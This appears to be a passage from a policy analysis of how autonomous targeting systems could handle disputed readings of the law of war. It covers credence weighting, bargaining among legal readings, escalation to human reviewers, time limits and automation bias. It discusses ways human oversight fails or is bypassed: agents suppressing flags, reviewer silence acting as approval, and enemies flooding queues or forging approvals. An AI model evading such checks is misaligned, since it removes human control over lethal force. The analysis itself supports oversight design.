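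Suppose the force has a third option, attacking the workshop while the man is out, which is worth 3 and which both readings permit. Attacking the man is then better only if the credence in the reading that permits it exceeds 13/14, or about 0.93. Credence weighting may be most useful for steering staff towards substitutes like this one.

However, the method can choose an act that is certainly unlawful if it is taken from ethics unchanged. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Susan, who does not know whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The book recommends the third, even though she is certain that it is wrong. That may be sensible in private life, but a state can't adopt a program that deliberately commits small violations to avoid the risk of large ones.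 Designers should remove every act that all the readings forbid before weighting the readings.

They should also remove acts that the state's own reading forbids. Otherwise credence weighting could loosen the rules. In Case C, a German system that gave a credence of 0.6 to the American reading of the tear gas ban might release the gas, even though the German manual prohibits it. A government could hardly justify letting a machine do what it forbids its soldiers to do, though it can have good reasons to hold machines to a stricter standard.

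Legal doubt also carries a risk that the averages don't show. Take 100 attacks on different bomb-makers at a credence of 0.75, each with an expected value of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.5. If the doubt were factual and the errors independent, about 75 attacks would be lawful and 25 unlawful, and the total would be close to 50. With legal doubt, the same question applies to all 100, so either they are all lawful and the total is 400, or they are all unlawful and the total is −1,000. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether people should give extra weight to bad outcomes, and say only that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated the same way. A government that wants to avoid repeating one mistake across a whole campaign has a reason to set the threshold well above 0.71.

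A reading with very little credence can dominate the decision if the designers attach an enormous loss to violating it, a related problem that philosophers call fanaticism. At 1 per cent credence and a loss of 1,000, the expected value of the attack is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −6.04. The large loss therefore rules out the attack, just as applying the strictest reading would. A cap on the loss prevents this, but somebody must also choose the cap.

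Weighting the readings requires values that can be compared across them. Gustafsson objects that moral theories provide no way to convert one theory's units of value into another's. This objection is weaker for Case A than it is in ethics. Killing a protected civilian is a grave wrong under both the American and ICRC readings, which differ only on whether this man is one, so the same loss value can be used for both. Case C is harder because the designers would have to compare breaking the ban on gas with shooting civilians whom the gas might have spared.

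### Letting the readings bargain

Another method avoids the exchange rate. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote. They believe a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which prevents an option with little support from winning by luck.

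In Case A, 55 delegates represent the American reading and 45 represent the ICRC's. If the American delegates all vote to attack the man, they expect a 55 per cent chance of an outcome worth 4 to them and a 45 per cent chance that the force only watches, which is worth 0, so their expected value is 2.2. A deal to attack the workshop is worth 3 to them, and the ICRC's delegates can accept it because their reading permits it. The parliament therefore chooses the workshop without anyone having to compare one side's values with the other's.

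But if the workshop were worth only 2 to the American side, its delegates would refuse the deal and win the final vote by 55 to 45. The machine would then attack the man, whereas under the expected-value rule with a loss of 10 it would not. The ICRC's delegates could still offer concessions elsewhere, since Newberry and Ord allow delegates to trade votes on one motion for votes on another. Such trading is a serious flaw for targeting, because a civilian's protection belongs to that civilian, and a program can't give it up in return for sparing a depot in another province.

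Bargaining also requires preferences, which the readings lack. The ICRC's guidance classifies the bomb-maker as protected but does not rank watching above attacking the workshop. Someone has to write the delegates' preferences, so the result still depends on the designers' values. Bostrom (2009), who published an early version of the bargaining idea, called it "a kind of metaphor" and a bit under-determined.

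Newberry and Ord concede that the parliament can also give inconsistent answers. With three equal groups of delegates, two thirds may prefer option A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A program that compares the options in pairs could then reach a different result depending on which pair it compared first. Considering all decisions together would remove the problem, but no staff could work through every future target at once. The parliament is too loosely specified to run in a weapon, though it may still help lawyers look for a compromise during planning.

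### What a credence measures

So far 0.55 has meant the probability that a reading is the correct law. It could also mean the probability that a particular court would adopt the reading, or the share of experts who accept it. These figures can differ widely. A government lawyer might think an attack 55 per cent likely to be lawful, expect a 30 per cent chance that a human rights court would uphold it, and find that eight of ten colleagues consider it lawful. With a benefit of 4 and a loss of 10, the expected values are −2.3, −5.8 and +1.2, so the attack has a positive expected value only when the colleagues' figure is used.

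Writers on law-following AI have examined the first two meanings most closely. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should refuse to take illegal actions for the people they serve. O'Keefe and colleagues write about American law in general, but they face the same question of how a machine should act when the law is unsettled. An agent that relies on its own judgment may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, because courts have the recognised authority to settle disputes.

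Predicting how courts would rule has limits, which matter even more in war. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. The same is true of most strikes, and a designer would also have to choose which court to predict. The Israeli Supreme Court has already called for unclear cases like the bomb-maker's to be examined individually, so even predicting its approach perfectly would not settle Case A in advance.

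The forecast must also exclude improper reasons for winning. When a state's own decisions don't settle a question of state law, American federal courts make an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. It would be improper to base that guess on a judge being easy to bribe. O'Keefe and colleagues would likewise bar an AI agent from counting on hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. A military system would also need to be barred from counting on secrecy. The evidence about a strike may stay classified for decades, which lowers the risk of an adverse judgment but has no bearing on whether the strike is lawful. The system should forecast what the court would hold if it heard the case with all the facts.

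Sometimes the law may have no answer yet. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish law that is hard to discern from law that is genuinely indeterminate. Designers who allow for this might put 0.45 on "lawful", 0.35 on "unlawful" and 0.20 on "unsettled". Someone who accepts the *Lotus* principle would add the 0.20 to "lawful" and get 0.65, while someone who presumes restraint would leave "lawful" at 0.45. The system would hold fire under either approach if the threshold were 0.71, but at 0.5 only the first approach would permit it to fire, so the program needs a stated rule for how to count the 0.20.

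*Law-Following AI* sets no threshold. It says that a complete ban on agents doing things they predict may be unlawful is probably wrong, at least for some laws, partly because it can be hard to predict how a law applies. It also leaves open whether a statute requiring law-following agents would intrude on the American president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. A Pentagon system that refused an attack permitted by the Pentagon's own manual would raise that question directly. Work on these questions is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars worked on them at a meeting in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

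### Panels, case records and language models

A panel of lawyers is the most practical source of credences. Each member should write down a probability and the reasons for it before hearing the others, so that the most senior lawyer does not sway the rest. The designers should keep every answer, not just the average. If five lawyers answer 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, the average is 0.55, but two of the answers are above the 0.71 threshold and three are below it. The designers should also choose lawyers from more than one state, because people who learned the law from the same manual will tend to make the same mistakes.

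Case records are better evidence of what courts do, but there are too few of them. It takes roughly 40 comparable rulings to distinguish a true rate of 0.55 from one of 0.71 with reasonable confidence, and the register's courts column has only three judgments, each on a different question. The rulings are also a skewed sample because prosecutors choose which cases to bring.

Language models can produce a credence for every entry in the register within minutes, but the usefulness of those credences depends on whether the model is stable and calibrated. A model is stable if it gives much the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. It is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the readings to which it gives a credence of 0.7 turn out to be right. A stable model may still be poorly calibrated, because it can give the same overconfident answer every time.

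No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure either property for disputed questions in the law of war. The nearest evidence is weak and comes from civilian courts. Village Magazine describes a test in which a model received legal briefs and oral arguments and forecast the justices' votes ten times per case. The article calls the forecasts often right or close, but the failures it mentions would be alarming in a target check. The model occasionally analysed the wrong case. It once predicted a 6–3 split that did not happen, although the justices it expected to dissent did write separately. Its output became "unhinged" in another case when it did not have the oral arguments.

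Running a model ten times does not solve the problem either. If eight of the ten runs classify the attack on the bomb-maker as lawful, the 0.8 measures how much the model's output varies, and the designers still don't know how often such an answer is correct. Checking that requires court rulings, and there are very few in this field. Designers could test a model on judgments issued after its training ended, so that it cannot recall the result, but most of those would concern other areas of law. Good calibration on contract disputes would be weak evidence that the model's credences about direct participation in hostilities are reliable. For now, a model is more useful for finding arguments that a panel has missed than for setting the credence.

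### Objections to deciding by credence

The 0.55 describes what the designers know about the law, so it does not imply, as a lawyer may object, that an attack can be partly lawful. MacAskill and colleagues answer a similar objection about moral truths with the digits of π. The thousandth digit either is a 7 or is not, but someone who has not worked it out can reasonably treat the chance as one in ten and bet accordingly.

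That reply justifies using credences to make a decision, but it doesn't make them a legal justification. A court that finds the attack unlawful will not reduce its finding to reflect a 55 per cent credence. An expected value is also a poor explanation to give the dead man's family, or an ally. Cox argues that human judges have the same difficulty. According to the abstract on Fordham University's *Courtney Cox* page, judges who respond rationally to uncertainty about what they ought to do will not give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines. Even so, a system can record which readings it considered and its credence in each, so that a reviewer can see how it reached its answer.

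The numbers also look more exact than they are, since nobody can justify a credence of 0.55 over one of 0.50 or 0.60. Designers can solve much of this problem by using a range. With a loss of 10, credences from 0.45 to 0.65 give expected values from −3.7 to −0.9, so the machine should hold fire whichever credence in the range is right. With a loss of 4, the same range gives expected values from −0.4 to +1.2, so the calculation does not settle the case and the system should pass it to a human.

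The objection that people can tune the weights is harder to answer. An officer who wants the depot in Case B attacked can lower the loss until the result turns positive, without having to argue about war-sustaining objects. People can manipulate a strict list too, but removing the ICRC from it is conspicuous, whereas changing a 5 to a 4 looks like routine adjustment. The best protection is to fix the credences and values before anyone has a target in mind, have different people set each, and show reviewers the point at which the answer would change. *Inescapable Uncertainty and the Judicial Role* (Jiménez, 2022) suggests that institutions might reduce judges' uncertainty by restricting the theories open to them. A ministry could similarly limit which readings may receive any credence.

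Fixing the numbers also has a drawback. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, warns that building a fixed objective into a machine can prevent it from taking account of uncertainty about what it should do. A credence-weighted system allows for doubt about the law but treats its own loss figure as certain. Every copy of the system also uses the same number. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar worry about a single judge whose ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent, and suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such disputes first. A panel should also review a revised credence for the bomb-maker.

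An enemy may try to keep its people just below the threshold. The bomb-maker's group could move him farther from the fighting or pay him as an outside contractor to try to lower the panel's credence. This is harder than exploiting the strictest reading, where one published prohibition is enough, because the enemy has to guess how a panel will react. But if the credence falls from 0.75 to 0.65, a fixed threshold of 0.71 protects every such bomb-maker. An expected-value rule that considers each target's importance protects fewer of them. With the wrong itself set at 14, an attack at a credence of 0.65 becomes worthwhile once the benefit exceeds 4.9 (0.35 × 14). The enemy would then divide the work among more people so that attacking any one of them brings less benefit than that, but this is slower and exposes more of them to arrest.

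The commander who approves the attack faces a different risk. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake about whether a type of conduct is a crime within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction is no defence. A mistake of law can excuse a defendant only if it removes the mental element of the crime, or if he was following a superior's order and meets the conditions in Article 33. Article 33 requires that he had a legal duty to obey the order, that he did not know it was unlawful, and that it was not manifestly unlawful.

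In Case A the commander knows what the man does and where he does it. If a court later holds that the man was protected, the commander can argue that he never intended to attack a protected civilian, because he believed the man had lost his protection. A prosecutor would answer that the commander knew every relevant fact and was wrong only about the man's legal status. The log of a credence-weighted system could weaken the commander's argument further. If it records that his screen showed a 0.45 chance that the man was protected, he can hardly claim to have been mistaken, since he acted while in doubt. A commander who followed the manual could more plausibly say that he believed what it said.

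This gives a force a reason to hide the credences from its commanders, who then could not question them. Responsibility also cannot simply pass to the machine, because, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes, concepts like intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. A government that uses credence weighting should therefore show the commander the numbers and record who set them and who accepted the remaining legal risk.

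## Sending disagreements to a human: triggers, routing and time limits

Some questions have to go to a person, because neither the strictest reading nor a credence calculation settles every case. Under escalation, the AI sends a person every attack on which the readings of the law disagree.

American policy does not require this step. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth, although a Pentagon official told CNN that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires only that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It adds that a weapon that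 cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. The directive does not mention conflicts between readings of the law, so a force that wants people to settle them has to design the procedure itself.

### What sets off a flag

Before each attack, the software compares the facts of the proposed act with the register of disagreements and checks whether the readings lead to different verdicts. In Case B, the oil depot, it flags the attack if the group only sells the oil. If nobody knows whether the group's trucks also refuel there, the question should go to intelligence staff before a lawyer, because one photograph of a truck at a pump could remove the legal dispute.

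The system should also flag a case when no act satisfies every reading, or when the range of credences extends to both sides of the threshold for attacking. An entry marked "unsearched" should go to the office that maintains the register, since a commander in the field can't do the research.

Missed flags are harder to deal with than unnecessary ones because they can go unnoticed. If the recognition software labels the bomb-maker in Case A only as "fighter", the system never looks up the entry on people who make weapons, and nobody learns that the attack was disputed. The same happens when a dispute is missing from the register. Blycha and colleagues concede a similar limit in their design, where clauses written in advance don't constrain anything their drafters left out. Lawyers could look for missed disputes by reading a random sample of unflagged attacks. At five a day they would read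 150 in a month, and if 2 per cent of unflagged attacks involved a missed dispute, they would expect to find three. Operators should also be able to raise a flag by hand.

The part of the program that proposes targets should not control when a disagreement is sent to a human. In the design by Blycha and colleagues, a separate component issues the flags, so the AI agent cannot create, suppress or bypass them.

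### When asking is worth the cost

The theory of when a machine should decline to answer goes back to Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition, one of the first analyses of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, handing the case to someone else carries a loss of d, and the machine's answer has probability m of being wrong. Chow's rule is to hand over the case when m > d.

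As *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains, this is the special case in which whoever receives the question always answers correctly. Later work on "learning to defer" allows for an expert who makes mistakes. If the human is wrong with probability h, the expected cost is m when the machine decides alone and d + h when it asks. It should therefore ask when

m > d + h

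In Case A, a machine that follows the American reading at a credence of 0.55 has a 0.45 chance of being wrong. Suppose asking a human carries a penalty (d) of 0.1. If the human's error rate (h) is 0.3, the total for asking is 0.4, so the machine should ask. If the error rate is 0.4, the total rises to 0.5 and the machine does better alone. Under Chow's original rule, it would ask in both cases. With only two possible verdicts, a machine that picks the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so under the formula it never asks once d + h reaches 0.5.

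This version treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The earlier values for Case A made the attack worth 4 if lawful and −10 if unlawful, with watching worth 0. At a credence of 0.55, a reviewer who is wrong 30 per cent of the time in either direction is worth

0.55 × 0.7 × 4 − 0.45 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.19

before the cost of asking. At 40 per cent the figure is −0.48. But a reviewer who wrongly approves only 10 per cent of unlawful attacks, and wrongly refuses half of the lawful ones, is worth 0.65 despite an overall error rate of 32 per cent. When a wrongful killing costs more than a missed target, a force should therefore care more about how often its reviewers wrongly approve than about how often they are wrong.

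The formula needs accurate probabilities, and a military designer doesn't have them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and cites later work showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimates have significant errors. That work proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data, which here might mean one for people and another for objects. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls Chow's rule inappropriate when the machine's confidence is estimated from data.

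*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes two alternatives. One compares estimates of the machine's uncertainty and the expert's. The other limits the share of cases the machine may hand over, so nobody has to quantify the burden of asking a human. A limit suits a headquarters with a fixed number of lawyers, but some disputes will get no review on a busy day.

When the law is disputed, h is almost impossible to know, because few courts have ruled on these questions and nobody can count how often the reviewers were right. The formula can still help check whether a proposed review makes sense. If the only available reviewer has thirty seconds and no legal training, d + h is probably high enough that asking him adds delay without improving the decision. The formula also omits the commander's authority, which the machine lacks, to accept a legal risk on the state's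 behalf or change the plan. A commander contributes that authority regardless of how accurate his legal judgment is.

### Who receives the flag, and what it says

A drone operator can confirm what is on the screen or break off an attack, but shouldn't have to decide which reading of the law is right. A legal adviser can explain the dispute. In American forces, judge advocates advise and the commander decides. Higher headquarters should take questions that will recur across many units or that only whoever issued the rules of engagement can answer. In a coalition, the system should also notify the red-card holder of each state whose forces are taking part.

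Under this division, Case A goes to the commander with a lawyer's advice, since the answer depends on what one man does for the group. Case B goes to higher headquarters, because the same question applies to every depot that earns the group money. In Case C, where fighters are shooting from behind civilians, only the commander on the spot has time to decide, and he needs a rule settled before the patrol left.

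For the depot, a usable message might read as follows:

"The system proposes one strike on the fuel tanks at the northern depot between 0200 and 0400. The group sells all the oil to civilian traders, and no military vehicle has refuelled there in 14 days of observation. Our manual permits the strike because the income sustains the group's war effort, but the mainstream reading forbids it because the oil makes no direct contribution to the fighting. The system found no substitute target. If it receives no answer by 0130, it will keep watching."

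The message describes one exact act, so that an approval covers nothing else. In Blycha and colleagues' design, the system carries out only the approved act. If a trader's family moves in beside the tanks, the approval should lapse. The message should link to the relevant paragraph of each source and list any alternative that every reading permits, which in Case A is an attack on the workshop while the man is out.

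Any credence in the message should be given as a range. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), a chapter on controlling autonomous systems, says that a commander can tell from a range how strong the underlying knowledge is. It also cites research in which information about uncertainty delayed decisions, but notes that people can decide faster if they practice with such information beforehand.

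### How long the person has

The reviewer's deadline is the time the opportunity will last, minus the time needed to send the question and carry out the answer. If a target will stay in place for 30 minutes, the message takes 5 and the attack takes 10, the reviewer has 15 minutes, so a 20-minute legal review would finish too late. Staff can expect to have days for the depot, but only seconds for the fighters behind the crowd. The bomb-maker may stay in the same house for weeks, but his devices could kill someone tomorrow, so the commander must base that deadline on the danger from the devices rather than on how long he will stay.

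The person also needs enough time for each flag when others are waiting. Suppose a system proposes 300 candidate targets a day and the readings disagree on 15 per cent of them. That gives 45 flags, which take 15 hours to review at 20 minutes each. Two lawyers working eight-hour shifts could just finish, provided the flags arrived evenly. If 15 flags arrived in one hour, five reviewers would need a full hour to clear them.

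Real systems may produce far more. Lyngaas quotes Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the American bombing campaign against Iran in 2025, as saying that his command's system let it "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". At the same invented share of disputes, 1,000 targets a day would produce 150 flags and 50 hours of review.

The most effective way to shorten the queue is to settle classes of dispute in advance in the rules of engagement. If 25 of the 45 flags concern depots like the one in Case B, a single ruling on such depots leaves 20 flags, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of review. The lawyers who write that ruling can take weeks over it and consult allies. A mistake in it would affect every such depot, but under case-by-case review, two reviewers with different views could approve burning one depot but not an identical one.

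The system can also drop flags where the dispute would not change the outcome. An attack on a depot beside a hospital may fail the proportionality test on every reading, in which case nobody needs to decide whether oil income makes the depot a military objective. The software should run the agreed tests before it looks for disagreements. If this removes eight more flags, the remaining 12 take four hours.

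Ranking the remaining flags by harm determines which ones go unreviewed when time runs out, though it doesn't reduce the work. A flag should rank higher if a wrong approval or a delay could kill many people. Staff with two hours for the 12 flags would then review the six most serious.

Blycha and colleagues would also use the record of past decisions to reduce the number of questions. A learning component could refuse acts or demand further approval as the responsible person would have, but it could not approve anything. If that person consistently approved one kind of act, the component could propose a clause permitting it, which the person would need to accept only once. This would save time but could turn the person's habit into a rule, so a lawyer should first check the reasons for the approvals.

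The proposed remedy for a flood of flags is less convincing. The system would either narrow what the AI agent may do or require a second approver. Narrowing the agent's authority reduces the queue, but if a second approver had to repeat each review, the 45 flags in the example would take 30 hours instead of 15.

### When nobody answers

Designers should make the system test the link when a reviewer doesn't respond. If the link works, the reviewer is usually busy or absent, and the system should send the flag to a deputy. If the link has failed, nobody can receive the flag, and the system has to follow instructions it already has.

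A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone equipment, which Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, includes a procedure for requests that go unanswered. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, each approval step must have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for raising delays to higher levels. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the secretary's front office. The memorandum concerns how quickly equipment reaches the troops and does not change the rules on its operational use. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department issued a corrected copy in November. A targeting staff could adopt the owner, the deadline and the signed refusal, with a limit of minutes or hours instead of 30 days.

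An approval that arrives after the deadline should have no effect, because the facts may have changed, but a late refusal should still stop an attack if the system can call it off.

Until an answer comes, the system can hold all fire, apply the strictest reading, apply the state reading, or follow a directive the commander gave beforehand. The table shows the results for an American system, with one possible directive in the last row.

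| Default | Case A: bomb-maker | Case B: oil depot | Case C: fighters behind civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all fire | Keep watching | Keep watching | No response |
| Strictest reading | Attack the workshop while he is out | Keep watching | No response |
| State reading | Attack the man | Attack the depot | Use tear gas |
| Commander's directive | Attack the workshop only | Attack only if military trucks refuel there | Use tear gas if the unit is under fire |

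Holding all fire is the simplest default and needs no legal software, but it also stops attacks that every reading permits and leaves the unit in Case C without help. American policy does not require it. Directive 3000.09 lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, but states that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". The policy may soon change. Blycha and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and that they had found no public sign of the update by November.

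Applying the strictest reading loses fewer targets than holding all fire, because the system can still attack targets that nobody disputes. However, it depends on a complete register, and in Case C it does no better than holding all fire.

If the state reading is the default, the force keeps its tempo and its right of self-defence, but the reviewer's silence has the same effect as approval. An overworked reviewer can let an attack on the bomb-maker go ahead by not opening the flag, and the log will contain no decision by anyone. A force that accepts this for planned attacks gains little from escalating disagreements. The default is easier to defend when troops are under fire and cannot wait.

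### Directives written before the mission

Devitt proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for periods when nobody can intervene. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A military directive would describe the system, the missions and conditions it covers, its legal obligations, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, and who is responsible for what. Legal, technical and operational experts would help the commander prepare it by working through simulated scenarios. They would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could follow each decision.

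For a legal dispute, the directive would state which reading applies to which kind of act. It should also record the readings the commander considered. Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information cannot be fully responsible for what he authorised, so a directive that left out the dispute over the bomb-maker would fail in its purpose of making him responsible.

Blycha and colleagues describe a technical design in which a mission plan pairs each paragraph of a military order with a rule that the machine can check. In their fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it is expected to lose contact. An onboard chip tests each manoeuvre against the rules and blocks any that break them. The drone's authority lapses at limits set in the plan, and it sends back its records when the link returns. Blycha and colleagues compare the officer who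 approves such a plan to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares, since each later trade is still the investor's act. The design remains untested, and the exercise involves no weapons.

Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and no conversation covers every possibility. War is at least as unpredictable, so the medical evidence is a reason for caution. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in 1982, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. She replies that designers can restrict an autonomous system to the few functions people can plan for, and that it will not depart from what they authorised. But that reliability is dangerous if the directive is wrong. A soldier who reaches the workshop and finds it full of children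 can disregard a bad order, but the machine will stop only if its checks cover that situation.

The analogy also fails because a commander's directive puts other people at risk. Devitt acknowledges that a commander, unlike a patient, isn't writing about his own body, but answers that the commander still risks legal liability and lasting moral distress. But the people near the target have not consented, so a commander cannot claim a patient's freedom. He can use the directive only to choose among acts that the state's own reading permits.

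These problems are smaller when the directive covers a small area and a few hours. The shares in the investor's example will be the same next month, but an order to "attack vehicles on the north road" may be reasonable at dawn and indefensible once refugees start using the road at noon.

### Combining the rules

Escalation works well as a way to relax the strictest-reading rule. The system carries out acts that every reading permits, refuses those that the state's own reading forbids, and sends the rest to a commander. The commander can then approve attacks on the most important targets that the strictest reading would rule out, perhaps including the bomb-maker, so an enemy who relies on that reading for protection can't be certain of safety. The drawback is a longer queue, because each reading added to the list can send more attacks to the commander.

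Credence weighting can shorten the queue by reserving review for the middle of the range. With the values for Case A, a reviewer who is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and an asking cost of 0.1 on the same scale, the value of asking at credence p is

0.7 × 4p − 0.3 × 10(1 − p) − 0.1 = 5.8p − 3.1

Watching is worth 0 and attacking without asking is worth 14p − 10, where p is the credence that the attack is lawful. Asking is the best choice when p is between about 0.53 and 0.84. The system holds fire below that range and attacks above it. If the reviewer is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the range shrinks to between 0.64 and 0.78. This approach saves the force's lawyers time, but it depends on numbers that nobody can verify. Nobody reviews attacks above the upper limit, where a mistaken credence would get people killed.

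A force could also follow its own state's reading of the law and send a human only the disputes that could lead to the gravest harm. This keeps decisions fast and uses the law commanders already know. But smaller disputes go without review, and many small mistakes could add up to serious civilian harm.

When a unit is out of contact, a directive works best if the strictest reading governs any situation the commander did not foresee. The unit keeps whatever right of self-defence the directive gives it, but if an unforeseen dispute arises over whether the system may attack a depot, the system does not attack. The drawback is that the system may have to abandon a valuable target because the commander did not foresee it.

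For attacks that can wait, the best of these designs seems to be applying the strictest reading unless a commander approves a departure from it, provided that higher headquarters has already settled the common disputes. The commander can then spend his time on the cases that need judgment. That design would fail in Case C, for which a directive based on the state reading is better suited.

### Floods of flags and cut links

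An enemy can use up reviewers' time by creating ambiguous targets. In the earlier example, 60 extra disputed sites a day would add 20 hours of review and delay decisions on genuine targets in the same queue. The enemy gains most if the default is to hold all fire. If the default is permissive, the backlog would instead lead to attacks that nobody had reviewed, which could help an enemy who wants civilian casualties to publicise.

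A single ruling on a whole class of sites removes much of this advantage, because sixty depots then need no more legal work than one. Separate queues for each area stop a flood of cases in one province from delaying decisions in another, and a reviewer held in reserve can deal with urgent cases. The enemy must also put some effort into making an ambiguous site look real enough to pass the agreed tests. The system should never become more permissive because its queue is long.

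The default also determines what an enemy gains by cutting communications. If the system holds all fire, jamming protects every target. If it applies the strictest reading, jamming protects only the disputed targets. If it applies the state reading, jamming protects none, but it still removes the human check. A directive is harder to exploit if the enemy doesn't know its contents. Jamming is also risky for the enemy, because a jammer gives away its position when it transmits.

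A system that waits for human approval will also act on a forged approval if it looks genuine. Blycha and colleagues propose verifying the sender's credentials and requiring separate approvals from several officers for some kinds of attack, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon's weapons to function as expected against enemies who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. A force that relies on sending disagreements to humans should therefore rehearse with jammed links and far more flags than its reviewers can handle.

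## Whether the human reviewer really decides

A commander can have the authority, the time and a working link and still approve whatever the software proposes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, the user acts on bad advice, for instance by approving a strike on a house that the software has wrongly labelled a workshop. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because no alert appeared, for instance by not asking about the bomb-maker in Case A, whom the software never flagged.

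*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research that attributes the habit to how people divide their attention. If advice is usually right, checking it rarely changes anything, so a busy person checks something else and misses the one time the advice is wrong. More reliable software can therefore make the habit worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

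### Why legal advice is harder to check

If an air defence crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the wreckage shows the mistake, and the crew will trust its equipment less next time. After a strike on the bomb-maker, the bombs stop and the scene looks the same whether he was a lawful target or a protected civilian. A court could settle the question years later, but few strikes reach one. A reviewer may therefore work for years without seeing the software make a legal mistake, and so come to see it as consistently accurate even if it isn't.

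Legal advice also takes more effort to verify. A reviewer can check a photograph of a truck in seconds, but he has to open the ICRC's guidance to check a summary of it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an output when it is harder to confirm independently. A language model's fluent prose may add to the problem, though *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but not directly tested in the studies it found.

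The reviewer's authority also matters. An American judge advocate asked whether the strike on the oil depot in Case B is lawful will answer from the manual, which permits the strike. Even without automation bias, that answer adds nothing, because the software has already applied the manual. The message to the commander should therefore present questions the software can't settle, such as whether the target is worth the legal risk and whether another target would serve the same purpose.

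### Experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they recorded an answer, saw advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong, and varied whether the adviser had finished extensive testing or was still going through it.

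People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of a change after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Confidence also mattered, as people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. These figures measure how readily people followed advice, and some of that advice was right.

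Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, rightly or wrongly, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. The researchers also used a model to estimate how often people followed the advice when it was wrong, which came to about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

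Both groups were much more likely to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Cadets did so in 44.4 per cent of the rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about Case A. Everyone could find the correct answer by comparing the shapes in front of them. They had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting officer may see the recommendation first. The cadets were volunteers who had not yet served as officers, and the researchers surveyed them three years after the civilians.

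Both kinds of mistake have killed people. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the incidents partly to faults in the automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of leaving the Patriot on its automated settings. Their account is short and relies on earlier inquiries. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner.

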